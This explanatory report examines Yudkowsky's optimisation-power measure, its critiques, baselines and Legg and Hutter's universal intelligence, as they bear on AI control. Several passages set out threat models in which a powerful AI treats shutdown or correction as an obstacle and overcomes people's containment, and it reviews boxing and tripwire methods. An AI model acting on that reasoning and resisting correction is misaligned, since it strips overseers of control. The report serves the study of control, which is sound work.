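# Optimisation power: comparing AI systems with human intelligence, and what the comparison says about control

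## What optimisation power means and why it bears on control

Optimisation power measures how far an agent pushes the world towards outcomes it ranks highly, beyond what would have happened anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the measure in a 2008 essay, *Optimization*. He wanted to compare very different kinds of minds, as well as processes that are not minds. The idea now supports an argument about AI safety that people may be unable to correct AI systems or limit what they do if those systems come to have far more optimisation power than people.

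Engineers can design a car, a chess engine can beat a grandmaster, and natural selection produced the rabbit over a few billion years. The engineers reason and test prototypes, while the engine searches through millions of positions. Natural selection has no foresight. Mutations arise by chance, and those that help their carriers reproduce spread. Chance alone would almost never produce any of these three results. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms would drive, and most ways of shuffling just the air conditioner's parts would stop it from working. In chess, winning lines of play are similarly rare among the legal ones.

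An intelligence test can't rank the three on a single scale because it can't be applied to natural selection. Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested adding up a system's memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and he objects that these measure what a system uses rather than what it achieves. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make the same point with engines in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but they all turn some other form of energy into motion, so a useful definition of "engine" describes that work and leaves out the parts. Optimisation power is likewise defined by the result an agent achieves and how likely a result at least that good would have been without the agent.

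### The basic terms

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy example small enough to illustrate every term. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, and an automated agent sets both switches. An *outcome* is one complete way for things to turn out, and there are four here. The table shows how much people value each outcome and how much a badly trained agent might value it.

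| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the badly trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better without saying by how much. People rank the crash lowest, the two delays above it, and the clear run highest. "Preference" here doesn't imply feelings. Yudkowsky allows the ranking to be implicit, so natural selection can have one, because it favours whatever reproduces more.

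A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, as the table does, and so measures how much better one outcome is than another. Only the ratios of differences between these numbers are meaningful. Avoiding the crash by turning only train 1 gains 0.4, and going from a turn by train 2 to a clear run gains 0.2, so the first improvement is worth twice the second. Doubling every number, or adding five to each, would not change that ratio.

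*Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a faulty controller sends both trains straight half the time and crashes them the other half. Its expected utility is 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 for certainly turning train 1, even though it often causes a crash. If people had valued the turn at 0.5 instead, they would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but the certain turn would have the higher expected utility. This is why Yudkowsky says that judging a plan with uncertain results takes a utility function, while a ranking is enough to judge an outcome that has already happened.

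The *baseline* is how probable each outcome would be if the agent did nothing or did not exist. If the switches come to rest at random, each outcome has a probability of one in four. If springs return both switches to straight, the clear run is certain.

Optimisation power, then, is how improbably good the achieved outcome is, by the agent's own ranking, compared with the baseline. Say the switches rest at random and an agent sets both to straight. It has hit the best of four equally likely outcomes, and chance would have done as well one time in four. The usual unit is the *bit*, one halving of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Going from four outcomes to one takes two halvings, so this agent has exerted two bits. (Yudkowsky's formula extends the same counting to any number of outcomes.)

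With the springs in place, an agent that leaves both trains on the straight track exerts no optimisation power, because the good outcome would have happened anyway. The badly trained agent, which ranks the crash first, exerts two bits by causing it. The measure uses the agent's own ranking of outcomes, so a high score can be very good or very bad for everyone else.

### Three uses of one phrase

Writers on AI use "optimisation power" for several different quantities. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page by a research group that works on the theory of agents, says that the terminology is not yet settled.

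Bits of improbability in an outcome are Yudkowsky's sense, and the main subject from here on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, his optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and it is one term in his equation for how fast machine intelligence grows. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, illustrates the difference. In a second essay of 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky remarks that Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, whereas the machine had to find good moves afresh in every game. The programmers' years of work count as optimisation power in Bostrom's sense, while Yudkowsky's sense refers to how improbable each win was.

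A related idea is the pressure that a training or selection process applies. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), "optimization pressure" is a parameter that sets how far a system's behaviour may move from a starting distribution as the system pursues a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Cross and colleagues use a similar parameter, which they call optimizing power. Setting it to zero leaves the baseline unchanged, and raising it shifts probability towards the outcomes that the agent values most. One version multiplies each outcome's starting probability by $e^{kg}$, where $k$ is the setting and $g$ is the agent's value for the outcome, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the junction example, with random switches and an agent that shares people's values, the chance of a clear run rises from 25% at $k=0$ to about 35% at $k=1$ and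 about 88% at $k=10$.

Increasing $k$ makes high-ranking outcomes more likely, so it is related to optimisation power measured in bits. But $k$ is an input chosen by the modeller, while an observer measures bits from the result. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* makes a similar distinction between power, which is the effect on the world that others can observe without knowing how the mind works, and effort or pressure, which depends on which search procedure is running and for how long.

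(Dovetail adds a further variant. By analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit of time, its researchers reserve "optimization power" for the amount of optimisation per unit of time. A figure in bits, with no clock attached, would not count as power in their vocabulary.)

Only the first sense is suitable for comparing AI systems with people. Design effort measures the work put into a system, and training pressure describes how the system was produced. Neither measures how much a person, an engine or natural selection achieves.

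### Steering and containing

In this picture, an agent has a ranking of outcomes and some amount of power to bring about the ones near the top. People who want to control it can work on the ranking or the power. Control therefore includes both *steering*, which means setting or correcting what a system aims at, and *containing*, which means limiting what it can bring about, whatever it aims at.

At the junction, we would be steering if we retrained the agent until it ranked the crash last, and containing if we fitted a mechanical lock that stopped both switches from being set to turn at once. With the lock, the badly trained agent would still rank the crash first but could not cause it.

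The distinction comes from Bostrom's book, which divides what he called the control problem into "motivation selection" and "capability control". The guide *Superintelligence 13* lists his methods for the latter, which include boxing (minimising the AI's contact with the outside world), stunting (limiting its abilities or the information it gets) and tripwires (testing the system without its knowledge, and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary). Most of these have drawbacks. For example, an AI has to interact with the world to be useful, so a perfectly boxed AI would be useless.

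The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws nearly the same distinction, between "motivation control" and "option control", in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He thinks the debate has focused too much on the extremes: an AI so well-meaning that people could trust it with any amount of power, or safeguards so strong that they would hold against an AI with the worst possible aims. In ordinary life, people rely on a mix of both kinds of control. Societies, for example, prevent crime partly by making it hard to get away with and partly by teaching children that it is wrong.

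Yudkowsky and Soares use "steering" for what an intelligent system does to the world, as when the chess engine Stockfish steers a game to checkmate. This report uses the word only for what people do to the system.

Control has two parts, containing a system and steering it, and optimisation power affects them differently. Containing a system means limiting its optimisation power, so a more powerful system is harder to contain. Steering changes the system's target without reducing its power. More power makes steering harder only if the system uses some of it to resist correction, and whether it would do so is one of the main disputes about control.

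The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss the danger at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. This comes close to human optimisation power, with the exclusion of foregone conclusions serving as a baseline. The definition also distinguishes losing control of an AI system from losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Writers often imply that the first leads to the second, but Chin and colleagues point out that it is not always clear how.

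### The control argument

Stripped of detail, the argument from optimisation power to loss of control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will come to exceed people in optimisation power.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from people's goals.
3. A stronger optimiser with different goals gets its way.
4. So people lose control.

The opening premise has to be about systems with *general intelligence*, the ability to achieve goals across many different kinds of task and environment. Stockfish far outplays every human at chess but threatens nobody, because it can only play chess. MIRI, in *The Problem* (2025), argues that nothing will keep AI at the human level once it gets there, and cites the program AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player.

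The case for differing goals rests on a contrast Yudkowsky and Soares draw between prediction and action. Two systems that become very good at predicting the weather will make similar forecasts, because their forecasts are checked against the same weather. But if Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, becoming better at choosing will not lead them to order the same pizza. Making a system more capable therefore tends to correct its mistaken predictions, but does not by itself bring its goals closer to anyone else's.

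Stockfish is again the standard illustration of the claim that the stronger optimiser prevails. Whatever plan a human opponent tries, the engine adapts its replies and still reaches checkmate. MIRI extends this to people who try to steer or contain an AI. Switching the system off or giving it a new goal would make its current goal less likely to come about, so both count as obstacles, much as a wall is an obstacle to a machine built to push a ball up a hill. On this account, that holds even if the system has no instinct for survival, as long as it is capable and keeps pursuing its goal. MIRI's researchers expect not just loss of control but human extinction if anyone builds such a system with anything like current methods.

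Yudkowsky preferred to talk about optimisation because none of this depends on whether a machine is conscious or "really" intelligent. He argues in *Optimization* that a program able to push the world a long way towards its own target is dangerous whatever we call it, and that a program with very little of this ability can do little harm or good.

The argument from optimisation power concerns a contest between a stronger agent and a weaker one, but people can lose control in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it. Chin and colleagues hold that systems far below superhuman ability can already cause people to lose some control.

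Nine cases help test these premises. Several are attempts to define a measure of optimisation power, and they help show whether "exceed people in optimisation power" has a definite meaning outside toy examples like the junction. Records of the length of tasks AI systems can complete are evidence on whether they are overtaking people. Chess games in which the engine starts with missing pieces show how large a material disadvantage greater skill can overcome. Other cases examine whether language models pursue a given goal with all their ability, what happens when a system optimises a proxy for its intended goal very hard, and whether strong optimisers would tend to seek power and resist correction.

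## Counting bits: Yudkowsky's measure of 2008

Yudkowsky's formula expresses how improbably good a result is as a single number. Take the outcome an agent achieved, add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes it ranks at least as highly, and convert the total into bits:

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as the one achieved})$$

Here $P$ is the probability under the baseline. The base-2 logarithm counts halvings, and the minus sign makes the answer positive. A random outcome would match a ten-bit result about one time in a thousand, and a twenty-bit result about one time in a million. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the raw improbabilities quickly become unmanageable. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he points out that shuffling a book's letters at random would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

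His essays are not entirely clear about where $P$ comes from. Sometimes he counts the possible outcomes as if they were all equally likely, and sometimes he asks how likely they would be without any optimisation. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who restate the formula in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), take $P$ to be someone's beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Several of the objections below depend on which reading one adopts.

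Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who criticised the measure in 2012, illustrates it with eight outcomes that are equally likely in the baseline. The agent ranks them without ties.

| Outcome achieved | Outcomes at least as good | Chance of doing as well without the agent | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second-best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third-best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
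| Fourth-best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fifth-best | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth-best | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Seventh-best | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The steps get larger towards the top. Moving from the worst outcome to the seventh-best adds about a fifth of a bit, while moving from second-best to best adds a whole bit. The lowest possible score is zero, which an agent gets if it ends up with its worst outcome. If no agent is present and one of the eight outcomes happens by chance, the average score is about 1.1 bits, so a single low score is weak evidence of anything.

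Bits add up across independent tasks. Suppose an agent achieves a result in the top quarter on one task (two bits) and in the top eighth on another (three bits). If the tasks don't affect each other, random outcomes would be at least as good on both only one time in thirty-two, which is five bits. This additivity is the main reason to use a logarithm, and it lets us measure an agent's optimisation power on one task without first describing everything else in the world.

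A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power*, thinking about machines that solve Rubik's cubes, noticed that the measure also keeps rising when a machine repeats the same task. A machine that always brings an eight-state puzzle to its best state scores three bits the first time and another three if someone scrambles the puzzle again, although the machine hasn't improved. The reader proposed using the average number of bits per attempt as the machine's power, and the running total as the amount of optimisation it has done. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel likewise define the power of an action as the average over the outcomes it might lead to.

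### What Yudkowsky wanted from it

One purpose of the measure was to provide evidence that an optimiser is at work. The score measures how surprising a result would be if nothing were aiming for it, so a very high score is evidence that the result did not happen by chance.

A reader objected that this resembles a common mistake in statistics. The evidence depends on how likely the result is with an optimiser as well as without one. If we knew that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits, a ten-bit result would be evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only one time in 1,024. The objection is correct, but it matters less when we have no idea how strong the optimiser might be.

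Another problem is that the ranking can be chosen after the fact. Thirty coin flips will produce some string of heads and tails. If we then suppose that a hidden mind wanted exactly that string, the mind has exerted thirty bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume a goal only if it shortens our description of what we observe. Describing this goal takes as many bits as writing down the string, so assuming it gains us nothing. If the same string came up again in the next thirty flips, and the thirty after that, assuming the goal would begin to shorten the description.

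The measure's other purpose is to help us decide when to describe a system by its goals. We don't need to say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as well. Goals are useful when we can predict where a process will end up but not how it will get there. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict either man's next move, and in any given position he would make the same guess for both. But he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

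*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns a related idea into a working measure. It scores a proposed goal by how much better than chance the goal predicts a system's decisions. The score indicates whether the system behaves as if it had the goal, while Yudkowsky's measure counts how improbable the system's success was.

Yudkowsky never expected people to calculate exact scores for most real problems. He compares optimisation power to ideal probabilistic reasoning, which nobody can carry out in full but which still shows what practical methods are approximating. The lack of exact scores makes the measure less useful for some purposes. In *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a reader looking for a mathematical treatment of AI risk complained that the measure could not help identify the pace of AI development. Armstrong replied that optimisation power was a good informal concept,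 and a better one than "intelligence", as long as nobody took it too literally.

### Bits, difficulty and ability

If we do take it literally, a higher score should mean a more capable agent. There are several ways for this to fail.

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's essays, pointed out that enlarging the space of outcomes can raise the score without making the task any harder. In Armstrong's version, an agent controls a printer and wants to print the smallest non-negative number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, 0 is the best of ten billion possible outputs and scores about 33 bits. On a twenty-digit printer, the same decision scores about 66 bits. Tyler's own example was compressing the human genome, where it probably makes no practical difference whether we search all programs smaller than one gigabyte or all those smaller than ten. If we count every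 program as equally likely, the larger limit would add about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program.

This objection works against counting outcomes, but it is much weaker against a baseline of what would otherwise have happened. If the printer would otherwise have produced a random number of up to ten digits, giving it room for twenty changes nothing, because the longer numbers had no chance of appearing. To use this baseline, though, we need to know what the printer would otherwise have done.

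The mismatch between bits and difficulty is harder to fix. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion that Armstrong started in 2012, compared subtraction with a hard logic problem. In the subtraction task, a program gets the numbers $x$ and $z$ and has to find the $y$ for which $x + y = z$. In the logic task, it gets a long formula made of "and", "or" and "not", and has to choose which variables are true so that the whole formula is true. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, while the logic problem can take an enormous amount of computation in the worst case. Yet if we choose the two tasks so that a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of solving either, both solutions are worth about twenty bits.

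The comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* give a similar case. Suppose a program has to output ten million ones and zeros. If the goal is that no two neighbouring digits match, only two outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. If the goal is that the digits form a sound file of a nice song, many more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, though writing a song is obviously the greater feat.

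Yudkowsky replied that the alternating pattern looks easy to us because we immediately see a short program that produces it. A solver that could only submit guesses and hear "right" or "wrong" would find the pattern harder than the song. He concluded that "impressiveness" is a more complicated notion, which has to take account of how people search for solutions, and that optimisation power is the simpler notion underneath it. I.e. the measure was never supposed to rank feats by difficulty. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it means that we can't conclude from a higher score alone that one system is more able than another. (Other critics objected that the formula leaves out the time and resources an agent uses.)

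The score doesn't measure how valuable an improvement is either. Armstrong remarked that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Another participant thought this was a fact about the problem rather than a flaw in the measure. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add no more than 0.01. For the control argument, this means an AI could far exceed people in bits and gain very little by it, at least on tasks where people already do nearly as well as possible.

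Armstrong also observed that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, because the king can have a palace built by asking for one. Similarly, a crude search program running on computers all over the internet may outscore a much better program on a single old machine. Armstrong did not consider this a drawback, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual situation. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can achieve more than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

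This feature is useful for questions of control because the number of bits reflects whether containment is working, which a test of intelligence would not. An AI with no connection to the outside world would score close to zero however clever it was, and its score would rise sharply if someone connected it to the internet.

The measure's dependence on goals is a more serious problem. Armstrong imagines two systems that differ only in their goals. One system's goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet, and the other's is to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. If neither can leave Earth, the first succeeds and scores highly, and the second fails and scores little. Yet the second is plausibly more dangerous, because it has a use for spacecraft and for the resources to build them.

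The opposite mismatch arises when a goal is very easy. One reader described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. That would happen about half the time anyway, so success is worth about one bit. The score is the same if the AI vaporises the coin and then surrounds the sun with machinery to power an endless check that the coin is gone. The score leaves out the effects on the rest of the solar system, including the people in it, because the AI's ranking of outcomes concerns only the coin.

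Finally, the arithmetic fails when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that an agent facing Armstrong's eight outcomes can only secure a gamble, with equal chances of the best outcome (three bits) and the fourth-best (one bit). The average is two bits, the same as for getting the second-best outcome with certainty. If the agent values the best outcome at ten trillion and the others at no more than 6, the gamble is worth vastly more to it than the certain second-best outcome. If we then raise the value of the second-best outcome to just under ten trillion, getting that outcome with certainty is worth nearly twice as much as the gamble. Both options stay at two bits throughout because the ranking of the eight outcomes doesn't change.

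Armstrong also tried treating every possible gamble as a separate outcome and spreading the baseline probability evenly over all of them. Certainty of the best outcome is then a single point among infinitely many, so its baseline probability is zero and its score is infinite. Even a minuscule chance of it would therefore have an infinite average score. As with the faulty train controller, comparing risky plans requires a utility function. In 2023 the measure also failed several formal tests that researchers had drawn up for any measure of optimisation.

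### The baseline problem

All of these scores depend on a comparison with a world that never came about. Armstrong noticed that this comparison is strange even in his own example, where each of the eight outcomes is supposed to be a complete way for the world to turn out. A complete description would include whether the agent exists, so no world containing the agent could have come about without it. Every such world therefore has a baseline probability of zero, and every score is infinite. To get sensible numbers, we have to decide what matters and treat a world with the agent and a world without it as the same outcome if they agree on all of it.

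Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe a way of doing this for an AI that people are about to switch on. They want to limit an AI's effects rather than measure its power, but they need the same baseline. The signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the world in which the signal is blocked. They describe each world by a vast list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. The list can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, because that would immediately reveal whether the AI was on.

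They also compare probabilities instead of two particular histories. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and as a result swings a very close election. The effect is large, but many other small events could have swung the same election, so each candidate's chances, judged in advance, are about the same with and without the AI. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) favours probabilities for the same reason, since in a chaotic environment a single imagined history without the agent would soon diverge from the real one, whatever the agent did.

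This baseline is about as well defined as a baseline can be, but it still leaves some questions open. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that if the signal failed, people would probably try to switch the AI on again.

It is also unclear which kind of absence to imagine. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes the world as it was when the agent started, the world in which the agent never acted, and the world in which it does nothing from now on. Suppose an AI has kept a city's lights on for ten years and the engineers who used to do the job have retired. The lights were on when it started, and the engineers would have kept them on if it had never acted, so by either of those baselines the AI has exerted very little optimisation power. But if it stopped today, the lights might well go out, so by the third baseline its score is high. The never-acted baseline is the right one for asking whether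 the AI outperforms the engineers, and the third is the right one for asking how much the city depends on the AI.

The choice of baseline also affects behaviour if designers penalise an agent for departing from it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that if the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to interfere with changes that people or natural processes cause. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent did nothing, it may rescue a vase and then break it, because the vase would have broken without its help.

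A deeper difficulty is that we may have to find the agent before we can imagine the world without it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we might compare the journey with random driving. If the route has ten junctions with three options at each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport, random driving succeeds one time in 59,049, so the friend has exerted about sixteen bits.

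But Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend drives at random. If he weighted possible journeys by how likely he thought them, the turns would vary but nearly all the journeys would end at the airport, so the friend's score would be close to zero. To get sixteen bits, Yudkowsky has to remove the friend's skill and intentions from his picture of the world but keep the car and the streets. He can do this because he already knows which part of the scene is the agent. Someone examining unfamiliar machinery would not know what to remove, so they couldn't use the formula to find out whether it contained an optimiser. At best, they could use it to confirm a guess they had made in some other way.

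Even when we know what to remove, we have to decide what replaces it. The friend's achievement is astronomically improbable if we compare it with an empty car, which would stay parked, but it scores zero bits if we compare it with a hired taxi, which would have reached the airport just as reliably.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described two buttons that take the same effort to press. One brings about the best world you can imagine, and the other gives you a taco. If we compare the results with all possible states of the world, the person who presses the first button has exerted vastly more optimisation power. If the baseline already includes the buttons and a hand that presses one of them at random, the best world is worth one bit. Both numbers are correct, but the larger one includes everything achieved by whoever built the button. The commenter concluded that working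 out the right baseline is "the entire problem, basically", because we would already need to know which things are easy and which are hard.

### A measure relative to an observer

These difficulties made some readers doubt that the formula describes anything real. In the same discussion, one of them argued that probabilities are in people's heads, while optimisation is supposed to be out in the world. If we learned everything about an optimiser, he argued, its success would no longer surprise us, and it would seem to stop being an optimiser. He compared the formula to defining an atom as whatever makes the hypothesis "an atom is here" predict well, which might help us detect atoms but couldn't be a basis for atomic theory.

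The reply was that Yudkowsky's formula measures optimisation but doesn't define it, just as we can measure an object's length without defining "object" as "a thing that has length". On this view, optimisation happens when a system's state moves up some ordering, and the bits measure how surprising that movement would be to an observer if no optimiser were present.

Another participant showed why knowing more about the optimiser need not lower its score. He considered a robot that tidies a room. He thinks the room would have one chance in 2,048 of ending up tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. Understanding the robot better doesn't change the score, because the probability is for the room without the robot. If he became surer that nobody else would tidy up, the score would rise. He added that anyone who dislikes reasoning about imaginary worlds can run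 a controlled experiment, with the same mess in two rooms and the robot in only one of them.

For a robot in a room, the baseline can be as reliable as any other experimental control, but estimating it takes many trials. A baseline probability of one in 2,048 takes thousands of messy rooms to estimate, and a twenty-bit score would take millions. For natural selection, or for an AI system whose actions affect a whole society, nobody can run the control, so the baseline has to come from a model that other people may not share.

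Some researchers accept this kind of relativity for agency in general. Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's choices, including where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

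If a person and an AI system each attempt the same task once, and outcomes are ranked the same way for both, the one with the better outcome can't have the lower score under any baseline. Observers with different baselines will still disagree about the size of the gap. But we need a baseline to compare results on different tasks or to add them into a total. The premise that AI systems will exceed people in optimisation power is about such totals, because it concerns generally capable systems.

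*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI adviser that can affect the world only through the messages it sends to one person. The paper defines the adviser's power as how far it can shift the situations the person ends up in and the actions they take, compared with the same person following their default behaviour without an adviser. This avoids the airport problem because it is clear from the start which part is the AI. But the definition measures only the size of the shift, not whether the adviser would rank the new situation higher, so it is closer to a measure of influence than to Yudkowsky's measure.

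### Opposed optimisation power

Armstrong suggested another variant, "opposed" optimisation power, which measures what a system achieves while people are trying to stop it. In *How to measure optimisation power* he allowed that a simple search program might have immense optimisation power if left alone, but thought its power would drop close to zero once competent agents tried to derail its goal. The control argument is about what happens when people resist a system, whereas an ordinary score can be high simply because nobody did.

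The eight outcomes can illustrate this too. Suppose a trading program reaches its best outcome if left alone, for three bits, but only its fourth-best if people interfere, for one bit. Suppose a computer worm reaches its fourth-best outcome either way. Their opposed scores are equal, but interference lowers the trading program's score by two bits and doesn't change the worm's, so the worm is the one that people have failed to control.

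Armstrong saw that the opposed score could mislead, because a very powerful system with a nearly unachievable goal would still score low. He wondered whether the difference between the two scores might be a better measure of power. But the difference is zero both for a system that achieves nothing with or without resistance and for one that gets its best outcome whatever people do. We would need both scores to tell these systems apart.

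The result also depends on what the opponents may do. Stockfish beats any human at chess, but only "short of turning Stockfish off", as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. Its opposed power is enormous when opponents can only make chess moves, but nil when they can switch it off. The control argument concerns systems that would treat being switched off as another obstacle to overcome.

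One participant in Armstrong's discussion proposed putting several optimisers in a room and seeing whose goal is achieved in it. He pointed out that this gives a meaningful ranking only if systems ranked far higher nearly always beat those ranked far lower. This contest doesn't require imagining the world without the agent, but its result applies only to those opponents and that room.

Opposition can also change the baseline. The AI that wants a coin not to land heads could exert only about one bit when nobody else cared about the coin. But if people are determined to get heads, and without the AI would fail only one time in a million, an AI that still prevents heads has exerted about twenty bits.

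## Averaging over environments: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

A program that tries every possible answer will eventually find the best one, so with no time limit it earns the highest possible score in bits, although few people would call it intelligent. Tim Tyler raised this objection in the discussion under *Optimization*, arguing that without some account of time, trials or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

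Suppose the program is looking for a single correct code and can test a million candidates per second. If there are $2^{40}$ possible codes, it needs at most 13 days to find the right one and so exert 40 bits of optimisation power. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible codes, so with $2^{80}$ of them the search may take 38 billion years.

*How to measure optimisation power* replied that the measure already includes time, because it scores the outcome. If someone is going to smash an AI after a year, and the AI spends that year on a search it can't finish, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The objector answered that exhaustive search would then have different scores after ten minutes and after ten years. That is true, but it is a problem only if we want to score the algorithm by itself. A particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, can have a definite score.

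This fixes the measure of power, but we still can't use it to tell which systems are clever. Two systems can both exert 40 bits of optimisation power, one by brute force and the other by understanding the problem.

### Power divided by resources

Yudkowsky uses bits to measure optimisation power, not intelligence. In *Optimization* he suggests dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it used, and in *Measuring Optimization Power* he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

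The definition includes "efficient" because of cases like natural selection. People can't yet build a butterfly, but Yudkowsky still calls evolution stupid by human standards because human engineers use vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. "Cross-domain" excludes narrow specialists. Beavers build good dams, but people can also build bridges and work out how to build things that none of their ancestors needed.

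The definition also deals with an odd consequence of equating intelligence with power. A reader remarked that a man would become much less intelligent if he lost his limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less *powerful*, and that if he could still shape the world as he wanted, he must be very intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense. He recommended a *production function*, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. For a factory, the inputs might be labour, machinery and electricity. For an AI system, they might be computing time, memory and data, and the function would give its performance on a task for every combination of them. We could then calculate how much performance improves when we add a little more of one input while holding the others fixed.

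Yudkowsky largely accepted the criticism in a reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he called his division "very naive". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits out of a trillion arithmetic operations with one that gets 80 bits out of two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A trillion is roughly $2^{40}$, so blind guessing at one operation per guess would get about 40 bits from a trillion operations and about 41 from two trillion. The first mind may therefore be no better than guesswork, but guesswork would almost certainly miss the target that the second mind found.

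He also had doubts about production functions. Economists can add up unlike inputs because markets put prices on them, but a society of foolish investors would set foolish prices. If an AI would give up one unit of memory for two units of processing, an observer can't easily tell whether memory is worth that much or the AI is bad at using its processor. Many of a mind's inputs and outputs are also information, which is hard to add up because a second copy of an essay is worth very little to someone who has the first.

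He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He argued that people rank above natural selection because human engineers with 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. But some pairs can't be ranked. For example, one chess program might play better when both have a second per move, and the other when both have an hour. A production function would describe both programs completely, but we still couldn't say which is more intelligent.

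Hanson had also asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which likewise lets people achieve unlikely goals. One reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since you can buy a phone that clever engineers designed instead of designing one yourself. That explains why wealth helps people achieve their goals, but it doesn't help us measure the buyer's intelligence. On Hanson's approach, wealth is one input among several, and intelligence is some feature of the system that lets it get more out of its other inputs. He admitted that such features are hard to identify. Researchers can study how people's output varies with IQ because most people's other resources fall within a normal range, but there is no normal range for the resources of arbitrary machines.

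### A reward in every environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also argued in the discussion under *Optimization* that bits are a poor guide to difficulty. He and Marcus Hutter, a specialist in the theory of learning agents, had already published a different kind of measure. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could set, rather than measuring how improbable a single achievement was.

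In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and summarised what they had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this sentence into an equation.

An *environment* is anything an agent can interact with in rounds. In each round the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well things are going. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

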